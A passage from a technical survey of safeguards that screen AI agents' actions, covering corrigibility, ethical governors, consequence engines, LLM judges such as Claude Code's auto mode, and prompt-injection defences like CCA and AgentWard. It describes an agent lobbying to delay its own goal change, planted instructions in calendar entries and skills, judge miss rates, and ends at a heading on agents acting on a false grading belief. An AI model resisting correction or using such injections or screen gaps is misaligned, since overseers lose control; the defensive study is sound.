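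The agent gives up one car, worth 2 points, for each step of lobbying. It gains 10 points for each step of delay, because ten petrol cars earn 20 points and ten electric cars earn 10. In the simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any influence. If one step of lobbying produced two steps of delay, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25 steps. Yet the agent's goals contained no contradiction, and it stopped making petrol cars as soon as anyone did press the button. A check of its goals would have found only a factory earning money in the way its designers specified, so detecting the lobbying would have required checking its actions.

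Adjusting the rewards helped only at one exact value. When electric cars earned 2 after the button press, the agent stopped lobbying, but at 2.5 it started lobbying for people to press the button sooner. Holtman adds a layer that calculates the right compensation at the moment of the press, so the agent gains nothing by influencing when it happens. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning the agent does not resist when authorised people change its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds, excluding those with forces strong enough to break it.

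Corrigibility matters for written goals too, because the reference that a goal check relies on can be wrong. The station's standing requirement is that one pump must always run. Suppose the receiving canal is about to overflow into the next district, and the operator orders both pumps off. Her order is correct, but a goal check rejects it, just as it would reject the same order from a saboteur. If the agent has learned its reference from a corrupted reward, the check will be wrong more often, and nobody will be able to find the errors by reading a file.

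The operator therefore needs a way to change the requirement. An attacker who can impersonate her can use any such way too, and an agent built to accept corrections will accept his as well. To tell the two apart, the agent has to check where the order came from. The goal check then depends on this source check, and a stolen password would defeat both.

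## Governors and consequence engines: screening plans for dangerous actions

An attacker who has stolen the operator's password still needs the agent to send the command that stops the pumps. A plan screen can catch that command just before it takes effect, but only if it can recognise danger. To detect dangerous actions, designers have tried fixed rules, simulations, separate checks by language models and probability estimates.

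### Testing an action against rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an *ethical governor* for armed robots. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it allows or blocks each proposed use of lethal force.

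The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these statements with stored prohibitions, such as those from the laws of war, and with obligations from the mission's orders. An attack may go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it, so the governor blocks any attack that the rules don't cover. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would harm bystanders least. It still blocks the attack if that harm is out of proportion to the target's importance.

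Arkin's group ran the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Its controller ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it because cemeteries count as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital and found one that spared both buildings, though the people in the taxi might have died. These scenarios show how the rules work but don't measure how often the governor makes mistakes.

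The governor applies its rules to statements about the world, and those statements can be wrong. If nothing in the drone's data marks the cemetery as a landmark, the governor won't apply the prohibition. Arkin's group explicitly assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately and report how certain it was. When certainty is low, the governor withholds force and the robot can try to get a better look. This helps only when the robot registers its uncertainty, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes.

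### Simulating each option first

Rules have to name the dangerous situations in advance. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, described a robot that instead works out where each action would lead. Its *consequence engine* is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, which the robot runs before it acts. In their introductory example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot rates the danger of each option from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

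| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous to the person, in this case bumping into her before she reaches the hole. The consequence engine evaluates the consequences of standing still along with those of the robot's other options. A governor that can only block actions would not protect her, because the robot could stand still without breaking any rule against dangerous actions.

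Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 cm square. A tracking system gave robot A, which had the engine, its own position and every other robot's. A second robot, H, represented the person and could not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, forced H to swerve, and then continued to its own destination, which also worked every time. In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved both in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

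A failed because its engine gave neither robot priority, so it tried to reach both at once and arrived too late for either. It succeeded when small random differences in starting position and timing made one robot appear to be in danger first, and A went to that one. Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. The engine also restarts every half second with no memory of its last choice. This corrects its predictions when H doesn't follow the predicted straight line, but it leaves A without the stable commitment that Bratman and colleagues recommended for agents with little time to think.

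The engine's predictions are only as accurate as its model of the world. Winfield and colleagues programmed that model in advance, so A could not respond to changes in its surroundings. If somebody had moved the hole, A would have avoided the old location and predicted that a path through the new one was safe. A robot can also use prediction to pursue bad goals as readily as good ones. In a later experiment, a robot waved its arms to stop a person from pressing the wrong button. Changing a single line of its code made it competitive, and another such change made it aggressive.

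### Asking a fresh model

It would be hard to write a complete rule book or a simulator for an agent that answers emails, edits code and books technicians. Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* proposes using language models to criticise the plans of language-model agents. Each reviewer is a fresh call to the model, made without the discussion that led to the plan.

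One reviewer might assess how the plan could fail, and another might identify its worst side effect. Several more would then estimate how likely that side effect is, and the software would average their estimates. If the danger exceeds set limits for severity and probability, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. Herd expects this to take few extra resources, because developers will already want to review whether plans work and can add questions about safety. He concedes that they will also want reviews that don't use too many resources or veto too many plans.

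Herd reports no test of the proposal. He does cite an improvement from 4% to 74% on an arithmetic puzzle to show that elaborate prompting can get around a model's blind spots. He also acknowledges that a reviewer is only partly independent, because any bias or hidden command in the description of the plan also reaches the reviewer. At the pumping station, the description would say that B is running, so A can be turned off. A reviewer asked for the worst side effect might well answer "a flood, if B stops", but rate this as unlikely because the plan says B is running. A better reviewer would ask how the agent knows that B is running. Herd doesn't consider the method reliable enough on its own for an agent that works unsupervised.

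The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, relies less on the agent's account. It is a prompted model that receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the computer's interface and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it rejects the action, it gives a reason and the agent proposes a different action. Because the guardrail reads the interface directly, it could detect a warning light for pump B that the agent had overlooked. But if the control-room display takes B's status from the log, the guardrail receives the same false entry as the agent.

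### What a proof can guarantee

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, shows that no general procedure can prove before release, for every agent, that it will never do anything unacceptable. Such a proof would make screens unnecessary. In Jilk's model, an agent is a program that chooses its next action based on the full history of its actions and perceptions. The rules of behaviour define a set of good histories G ⊆ H, where H is the set of all possible histories. The rules must be *non-trivial*, meaning that some histories are good and others aren't, and *viable*, meaning that an agent that has behaved well so far always has a good action available.

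Jilk then applies Rice's theorem, which says that no program can determine for every program whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Always choosing good actions is such a property. (His formula for viability lets the good action depend on a perception that arrives only afterwards. The proof needs an action that is good whatever the agent perceives next, which is also what his description calls for.)

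Suppose a verifier could determine whether any given agent will ever stop both pumps. Someone could write an agent that runs an unrelated program, one step per cycle, and stops both pumps only if that program finishes. This agent is safe only if the program runs forever, so the verifier could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

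The theorem rules out a single verifier that is right about every possible agent. Designers can still prove things about a particular agent. An agent that never acts, for example, breaks no rule against harmful actions. Designers can also restrict how programs are written, or accept a verifier that rejects some safe programs, as CaMeLoT does. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a verifier could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. Jilk's more practical objection is the amount of work, since a proof about a learning agent has to cover everything it might ever perceive, and developers need a new proof whenever they change the code.

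A governor at the output avoids much of this. It receives the history so far and one proposed action, and releases the action only if the result is still in G. In the example, the governor doesn't need to work out whether the unrelated program will ever finish. It only has to block the command to stop both pumps if that command arrives. If the rules are viable, the governor can always find a good action to substitute, by trying each one if necessary. The governor is a small program that developers can verify once and leave in place while the agent behind it learns or changes.

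For the governor to work, a program must be able to decide whether a history is in G, and some sensible rules don't meet this requirement. The rule "never create another agent that will misbehave" brings back the original problem, because applying it means verifying the new agent. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, but this limits what successors can be like, and it may be hard to tell whether an agent has installed the governor correctly. The rules must also forbid tampering with the governor, and they must be revised whenever the agent's sensors or motors change, because the same signal may then have a different effect.

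Jilk is more sceptical of checks on an agent's intentions. He imagines a component whose only output is "my next action will be good" or "my next action will be bad". Its developers make it always output the first message, and can easily prove that it does. The proof is worthless because the rest of the agent determines what the agent does. Jilk sees a milder form of the same fault in designs that verify an agent's high-level decisions but leave perception and movement to other software. Developers might prove that such an agent never decides to kill a human, but the proof depends on what the agent counts as killing, and no list of methods is complete. Replacing the list with "never cause a human's death" still leaves the problem of defining "cause".

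At the pumping station, a verified decision layer could contain the rule "switch off A only if B is running". If the agent wrongly believes that B is running, its decision to switch off A can flood the district even though the layer applied the rule correctly and the proof still holds. A governor at the output is closer to the agent's effects on the world, but it still checks commands rather than their consequences. To guarantee good outcomes, designers would need a complete model of the world, including the people in it.

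Jilk concludes that researchers should stop talking about certainty. That is a fair reply to anyone who promises a proof of safety, but it is little help in judging how much a screen reduces the risk. His argument concerns agents with general intelligence, and he allows that these methods may be useful in narrow domains, such as a station with two pumps.

### Estimating the probability of harm

A screen that can't determine for certain whether an action is harmful can estimate the probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this estimate with Scientist AI, a model that has no goals of its own. Its training rewards it for explaining a fixed body of data and never for what happens as a result of its answers. When an agent proposes an action, the model estimates the probability of various harms, and the system blocks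 the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A model with its own goals might misreport the danger to further them.

The model considers several theories of the situation at once. If τ stands for a theory and a for an action, the estimate is an average weighted by how probable each theory is:

P(harm | a) = Σ P(τ | data) × P(harm | a, τ).

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the theory that the note about pump B is right, and 0.05 to the theory that it is wrong. If switching off A causes a flood with probability 0.001 when B is running and 0.6 when it isn't, the average probability of a flood is about 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would let the command through. A more cautious screen could use the worst estimate from any theory that is still plausible, which is 0.6, and block the command.

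*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compared screens of both kinds over 10,000 episodes of a simple simulated game in which harm meant the agent's death. The averaging screen prevented every death at a low threshold, but the agent died often at higher thresholds. Even a "cheating" screen that was given the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. This is unsurprising, since an agent that takes 25 independent actions, each with a risk just under 10%, has about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. The screen based on the worst plausible theory tended to overestimate danger, but with its least cautious settings it usually underestimated the danger of actions that did harm half the time.

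A follow-up, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares acting with holding back. The screen blocks an output if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is the threshold. If leaving pump A on carries a flood risk of 0.001 and switching it off carries a risk of 0.03, the difference is about 3.4. If A's bearing is about to seize, leaving it on may be just as risky as switching it off. The difference is then zero, and the screen has no reason to block the repair.

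The most useful part of this design for the pumping station is how it stores text. The 2026 paper requires the system to record most documents as claims, in the form "someone claimed x", with the author and date, and to treat x itself as a hypothesis. The note therefore enters the calculation as "an unsigned note claims that B is running", so the calculation can include the theory that the note is wrong. If the agent passes on only "B is running", the calculation omits that theory and the estimate falls from 0.03 to 0.001.

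So far this is a research programme. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting text into claims but gives no finished method. Its main result is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a model that misjudges harm in the coordinated way needed to cause a disaster. This guarantee is relative to what the model could infer from its data, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The design also treats direct measurements as facts, so a stuck meter could cause a false reading to be recorded as fact unless the system records only what the meter displayed.

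### A screen in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a screen for dangerous actions that developers use every day. The agent originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a replacement for most of these requests. Harmless operations such as reading a file go ahead unchecked. A language model, called an *LLM judge*, decides whether riskier ones are acceptable before the agent carries them out.

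The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something. It also withholds what the agent's tools return, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. The judge works in two stages. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged:

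| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The second stage makes the system less strict, because the judge blocks an action only if both stages flag it. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier level, while misses roughly tripled. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

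In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the matter to a person. A similar limit could have helped in Copperhollow, where the inhabitants repeated impossible acts hundreds of times.

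Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the judge with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, which is good evidence that people tire of approving things. The overall refusal rate probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

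The August report also describes attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. The main change was to give the judge more information about the environment it protects. It now checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private, and it is given the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic added new rules on handling data at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to the extra information. But the change is a step toward what the pumping station example requires, because the judge now has a source of facts besides the user's words and the agent's commands.

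### The command to switch off pump A

When the maintenance agent relies on the false note and proposes to switch off A, the outcome depends mainly on what the screen reads about pump B:

| Screen | What it has on pump B | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Governor that reads the agent's memory | "B is running" | allow |
| Consequence engine that starts from the agent's memory | a simulated pump that is running | allow |
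| Fresh model that reads the agent's plan | "B is running, so it is safe to stop A" | probably allow |
| Judge that sees only the request and the command | nothing | allow |
| Harm estimator that reads the log as a set of claims | "an unsigned note claims that B is running" | depends on the threshold |
| Governor with its own current sensor on B's motor | no current | block |

The governor in the first row approves the command for the same reason that the agent proposed it. The consequence engine does more work and reaches the same result. It may simulate hours of heavy rain, and the district stays dry every time because the simulated pump B is running. For this error, the miss rate of both screens is 100%, however well their designers wrote the rules or the simulation. (How often different screens miss the same cases in practice is a matter for measurement.)

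The judge in the fourth row never sees the agent's false belief, so it doesn't inherit it. It approves the command because the command carries out the operator's request to take A out of service. Withholding the agent's account keeps a misleading argument from the judge, but doesn't supply the missing fact. A stricter judge could refuse every command to stop a pump unless it has evidence that the other one is running, but it would also refuse correct commands until somebody gave it that evidence.

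The governor in the last row applies the same rule to its own sensor reading, as an interlock would. Unlike a bare interlock, it can also report why it blocked the command, which gives the agent grounds to doubt the note. A governor like this misses the danger only if its own sensor also fails. If the governor and the agent's memory both get their data from the same meter, the governor has no independent measurement, even if it runs on a separate computer.

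A designer also has to know what to measure. At the station this is easy, because the danger depends entirely on one fact about one other pump. An agent that does tasks across a company's computer systems could do harm in thousands of ways, each depending on different facts, and nobody will have installed sensors for all those facts.

Even a correct measurement can go out of date. Suppose B is running at nine o'clock, so the screen approves the command and the technician takes A apart. At five past nine, B trips. The agent has sent no new command, so a screen that only reviews commands has nothing to block. To prevent the flood, some part of the system has to keep monitoring B and evaluate the consequences of doing nothing, as Winfield's robot did when it left its route to stop another robot from falling into the hole.

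## Designs that combine several checks

Each kind of check misses errors that another might catch, so some designers build several into the same agent. Three recent designs that do this differ mainly in what one check passes to the next.

### A plan made in advance and a judge for exceptions

*Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against prompt injection that commits the agent to a plan before it reads any outside text. The design is based on the claim that a planted instruction, however well disguised, must eventually make the agent call an unexpected tool or use a value from the wrong source. Either would show up as a departure from the plan.

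The plan is called the Intent Graph. It lists the tool calls the task needs and the order in which they may happen. In one example, the user wants a follow-up meeting at 10:00, or at 16:00 if 10:00 is taken. The graph amounts to this:

```
read the calendar for 19 May
    if 10:00 is free:   create the meeting at 10:00
    if 10:00 is taken:  create the meeting at 16:00
```

An ordinary program compares each action the agent proposes with the graph. It tests whether the action may follow the last approved one, and whether every argument comes from the user's request or from the output of an approved step. If both tests succeed, the agent acts at once. If either fails, the program calls a slower second tier, the Tiered Adjudicator, which calculates an "intent alignment score":

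S = 0.1 S_sem + 0.7 S_causal + 0.1 S_prov + 0.1 (1 − S_risk).

- S_sem measures how close the action and the agent's stated reason are in meaning to the user's request. A small language model turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares them.
- S_causal is a language model's judgement of whether the action helps to complete the task. The model reads the request, the actions so far, the text that prompted the new action and the agent's reason for it, then gives a score from 1 to 10.
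- S_prov is the trustworthiness of the source that prompted the action.
- S_risk is a fixed danger rating for each tool, from 0.1 for reading a file to 1.0 for sending money.

The adjudicator approves the action if S is at least 0.5.

Suppose somebody has hidden a message in a calendar entry, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to email a link to Alice before doing anything else. The agent reads the calendar, which the graph allows, and then proposes the email. No email appears in the graph, so the program calls the adjudicator. In another run, the 10:00 entry says that the project file gives the real time, and the agent proposes to open that file. This is also a departure from the graph, prompted by the same calendar. The risk ratings below come from Liang and colleagues, while the other scores are made up for illustration, with the model's score divided by ten:

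| Part of the score | Weight | Email a link to Alice | Open the project file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness in meaning | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Contribution to the task | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Trust in the source | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety of the tool (1 − risk) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | **0.28** | **0.74** |

The adjudicator rejects the email and suggests a next step, such as creating the meeting the user asked for. It approves opening the file and adds that step to the graph so later steps can build on it.

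Under these weights, the language model's score mostly determines the decision. If the model gives an action 8 out of 10, the total is at least 0.56 and the adjudicator approves it, even if the action is a money transfer prompted by the least trusted source. Liang and colleagues say that dangerous tools should face stricter scrutiny however reasonable the motive looks. But switching from reading a file to sending money changes the total by just 0.09, and a two-point increase in the model's score outweighs that.

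The first tier also stops less tampering with arguments than its designers claim. Its check on where arguments come from catches a value that comes from a source the plan doesn't mention. But if an attacker has altered Bob's address in the meeting notes, the value still comes from a source the plan approved, so the Intent Graph lets the message through and the adjudicator, which does consider trust in the source, never runs. CaMeL would hold up that message.

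The false note about pump B gets through as it did under CaMeL's laxer policy, by selecting a branch that was already in the plan. The claim that harm must show up as a departure from the plan is therefore true, at best, only of harm caused by planted instructions.

### What the tests of CCA measured

Liang and colleagues ran CCA on AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank and other environments on which several groups have tested CaMeL. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 served as both agent and adjudicator. The attacks presented the planted instruction in four ways, the most effective being an "important message" that claims to come from the user. The rival defences were a classifier that looks for planted instructions (DeBERTa), a method that marks outside text as data (Spotlight), a reminder of the user's request (Repeat Prompt), and MELON, which reruns the agent's steps to find actions that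 don't depend on that request. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average | "Important message" attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved under attack | Tasks solved without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.99 | 41.31 | 81.67 | 89.69 |
| DeBERTa | 2.27 | 7.59 | 42.97 | 53.61 |
| Spotlight | 12.36 | 42.78 | 82.67 | 91.75 |
| Repeat Prompt | 4.98 | 18.44 | 63.14 | 59.79 |
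| MELON | 0.16 | 0.63 | 43.76 | 72.16 |
| CCA | 0.34 | 0.84 | 86.43 | 87.63 |

CCA stopped almost as many attacks as MELON and solved far more tasks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 949 attack cases, so CCA and MELON probably differed by two cases on the hardest attack. Without an attack, CCA solved 85 of the 97 tasks, compared with 87 for the unprotected agent.

The average in the first column makes the test look broader than it was. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time even against an agent with no defence, so nearly all the evidence comes from the fourth, the "important message". The wording of the attacks was fixed in advance, and none of them addressed the adjudicator, an obvious target because its language model reads both the planted text and the agent's explanation. To guard against this, Anthropic withholds both from the judge in Claude Code.

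The result holds across models. On the hardest attack, CCA cut the attack's success rate from 32.14% to 1.69% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 20.89% to 1.90% with GPT-4.1-mini. However, CCA also lowered the share of tasks GPT-4.1-mini solved when there was no attack, from 72% to 66%. Over five runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack success rate averaged 0.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points.

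CCA used an average of 3,857 tokens per task, compared with 12,772 for MELON. In a separate comparison, removing the Intent Graph raised CCA's token use from 5,975 to 8,105, and more than doubled it in the banking tasks. The graph saves tokens because the adjudicator doesn't have to judge every step. It is harder to say how much security the graph adds, because Liang and colleagues report token use without it but not how many attacks succeeded.

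They did test the parts of the adjudicator's score, with the model Kimi K2 as the agent:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.50% | 74.18% |
| Full CCA | 0.53% | 82.51% |
| Without contribution to the task | 4.95% | 66.49% |
| Without tool risk | 1.58% | 81.98% |
| Without trust in the source | 1.48% | 83.46% |
| Without closeness in meaning | 0.74% | 83.56% |

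Removing the language model's judgement did the most harm. However, Liang and colleagues moved most of its weight to closeness in meaning, which rose from 0.1 to 0.8. This row therefore shows the effect of replacing the judge with a comparison of wording, and a planted instruction can easily be worded to suit the task. Removing either of the two fixed ratings, which need little computation, roughly tripled the number of successful attacks, from about 5 to about 15. This is surprising because each carries only a tenth of the weight. They seem to decide borderline cases. Closeness in meaning added almost nothing.

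### AgentWard and the warnings it carries forward

In CCA, the adjudicator hears about a step only after the first tier has rejected it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, propose keeping every check on all the time and letting each one read the warnings of those before it. They built a prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can install new skills, keep long-term memories and run commands on its owner's computer. It has five layers:

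| Layer | What it guards | What the prototype looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Scan | skills, plugins and settings | malicious skills, unsafe settings |
| Input Sanitization | web pages, documents and tool results | signs of planted instructions |
| Cognition Protection | the agent's memory | suspicious changes to memory files |
| Decision Alignment | plans and choice of tools | responses that an LLM judge finds out of line with the task |
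| Execution Control | commands | patterns typical of dangerous commands |

When a layer finds a threat, it writes a structured record with the type of warning, a description of the threat and the evidence. The record stays in a store for the whole session, and later layers can use it.

Zhang and colleagues follow one attack through the layers. A user installs a skill with a harmless description, but its files contain disguised instructions to steal passwords. Foundation Scan detects that the files don't match the description. Because the instructions are partly hidden, the evidence is too weak to block the skill, so the layer records a warning and lets it load. Later, during an ordinary programming task, the agent plans to read a sensitive file and send its contents elsewhere. Decision Alignment compares this plan with the user's request and the earlier warning, and flags it as outside the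 task. Execution Control then tightens the agent's permissions for the session and blocks the attempt to read the file.

In the second case, a web page contains text meant to make the agent write malicious instructions into its long-term memory. Even if Input Sanitization misses the text, Cognition Protection can block the change to the memory file, which keeps the instructions out of later sessions.

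The two cases show that the prototype can carry a warning from one layer to another, but not how often this changes the outcome. Even without a warning, Execution Control might have recognised the attempt to read a password file. Testing this would require a second run with the shared store switched off. Zhang and colleagues give no overall success rates and say they weren't aiming for exhaustive coverage. The more ambitious parts of the design, such as a library of past attacks that would help earlier layers recognise what later ones caught, remain proposals.

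### Maximising reward under a limit on risk

The Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture, or R2A2, puts the checks inside the agent's planning. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) offers it as a blueprint. A language model proposes actions based on a store of beliefs and memories. A "world model" predicts each action's outcome and estimates its reward and risks. A filter blocks unsafe plans, and a reflection module reviews the agent's decisions for contradictions and broken limits.

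The mathematics comes from the constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that has to earn reward without exceeding a budget for harm. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cₖ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₖ for every k.

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, Cₖ is the amount of one kind of harm, such as a leak of private data, and dₖ is the limit on how much of that harm the agent may cause on average. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Because harm has its own limit, a large reward can't make up for exceeding that limit, whereas it could if the designers subtracted harm from reward at a fixed rate.

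To stay within the limit, the agent puts a price λ on risk and adjusts it as it goes. With one kind of harm, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q_R(a) + λ (d − Q_C(a)),

where Q_R and Q_C are its estimates of the action's reward and harm. It then adds η (Q_C(a) − d) to the price, which can't fall below zero. The price goes up after an action riskier than the limit and down after a safer one.

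Suppose the maintenance agent faces the same choice every week and treats each week separately. Switching off A straight away is worth 10 and has an estimated flood risk of 0.03. Checking pump B first is worth 8, because of the delay, and has a risk of 0.001. The limit d is 0.01, η is 1,000 and the price starts at 0. Each risky choice raises the price by 20, and checking first is the better option once the price passes 69. So the agent takes the risk four times before it starts checking first. Each week that it checks lowers the price by 9, and after two such weeks the agent takes the risk again. In the long run it skips the check about three weeks in ten, which keeps the average risk at 0.01.

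That solution is correct for the problem as stated, but an operator probably wouldn't want it. Under a limit on average harm, an agent that maximises reward will cause as much harm as the limit allows if that increases its reward. This may be fine for wasted electricity, but for floods the designers would want the filter to block any single action whose risk is too high. Su and colleagues include a filter but don't specify its threshold. The quantitative guarantees they claim also depend on the estimates, which a false belief about pump B would distort, just as it caused the consequence engine to err.

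*DreamGuard* (2026) is a separate guardrail similar to R2A2's world model. It predicts the state that would follow a proposed action and estimates both the immediate danger and the risk accumulated over earlier steps. It can allow the action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak.

### The three designs against the four checks

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, classes CCA as a research prototype. It is nevertheless the only one of the three designs with measured success rates:

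| Check | CCA | AgentWard | R2A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | **Tested:** origin of arguments, fixed trust ratings. **Proposed:** ratings that change with experience | **Built, shown in two cases:** scan of skills and incoming text | None described |
| Consistency check | None | **Built, shown in one case:** check on changes to memory files. **Proposed:** search for contradictions in memory | **Proposed:** reflection on contradictions |
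| Goal check | **Tested:** comparison of unplanned steps with the user's request | **Built, shown in one case:** LLM judge | **Proposed:** human feedback, reflection on values |
| Plan screen | **Tested:** Intent Graph, tool risk ratings | **Built, shown in two cases:** patterns of dangerous commands. **Proposed:** rollback, monitoring of resources and network traffic | **Proposed:** simulation of consequences, filter |

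The consistency row is the weakest. CCA compares actions with a plan, not beliefs with each other. AgentWard's prototype looks for suspicious memory edits, and an honest mistake in a log would not look like one.

### Whether layers should share what they find

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeHarness* that checks should share evidence, because an attack may leave too faint a trace at each stage for any single check to act on. In their four-layer design, the system checks actions more strictly after suspicious input. After a confirmed attack, it returns the agent to an earlier saved state and restricts its tools. The design reduced successful attacks by about 42% on average compared with an unprotected agent. That figure covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much linking them helped.

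Layers that pool their observations can block an action that each would allow on its own. Suppose 1 in 100 notes in the station's log is false, and each layer blocks an action when it estimates that the note behind it is more likely false than true. One layer detects that the note is unsigned, another that it replaced an entry made an hour before, and a third that it appeared just before the request to stop A. Suppose each of these signs is five times as common among false notes as among true ones. With only one sign, a layer estimates a 5% chance that the note is false and allows the action. If the layers pool all three signs, and the signs are independent, the estimate rises to 56% and they block the action.

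The calculation goes wrong if the signs aren't independent. If the second and third layers flag a problem only because of the first layer's warning, the agent counts one piece of evidence three times, much as BeliefBank's solver would have counted the scheduling agent's repetition of the note as new evidence. To avoid this, layers should pass on what they observed and where, as well as their level of suspicion. *Taming OpenClaw*, an earlier scheme from some of AgentWard's designers, partly does this by attaching a trust level to each input and passing that level to later stages.

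Sharing also lets one layer's mistake spread to the others, and approvals are more dangerous to share than warnings. When CCA's adjudicator approves an unplanned step, it adds the step to the Intent Graph. If the approval was a mistake, the first tier will still accept that step's output as a legitimate source of arguments from then on. In the full design, the approval would also raise the trust rating of the source that prompted the step, making the next approval slightly more likely. Liang and colleagues kept the ratings fixed in their tests, so nobody knows how quickly mistaken approvals would build up. They did test the graph updates, and these were harmless and slightly useful against the attacks they tried. Removing the updates lowered the share of tasks solved under attack from 86.47% to 84.19% and left the share of successful attacks about the same.

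AgentWard sensibly lets a warning from one layer make later layers stricter, while later layers can still block an action that an earlier one allowed. Under this rule, errors can spread between layers only as false alarms. An attacker could exploit this by planting harmless text that looks suspicious, so that the agent loses tools it needs. But blocking a needed action usually does less harm than allowing a dangerous one. AgentWard doesn't follow the rule completely, because Decision Alignment can also mark a decision as trusted and Execution Control can inherit that mark. Removing the mark would require little more than some repeated checking.

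R2A2's checks share the most, because the planner, the world model and the reflection module all start from the same beliefs. A false entry there reaches every check. Keeping the messages between checks separate wouldn't help, because they all draw on the same memory. Layers that exchange nothing can also share a weakness if they run on the same language model or use the same detection method. Zhang and colleagues therefore want each layer to work on a different principle.

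For the pumping station, it is probably best for the layers to share observations and warnings but take separate measurements. The layer that reads the log can report that the note is unsigned, so that the final check applies a stricter test. The final check should still rely on its own sensor, even if every earlier layer found nothing wrong. AgentWard's current prototype would produce no warning to pass on, because "pump B is running" contains no planted instruction, suspicious edit to memory or dangerous command.

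## A shared false belief in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Agents can also form a false belief from an accurate document. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents came to believe something false about how the company would grade their work, although nobody had lied to them. They acted on this belief for days, which led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

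### What happened

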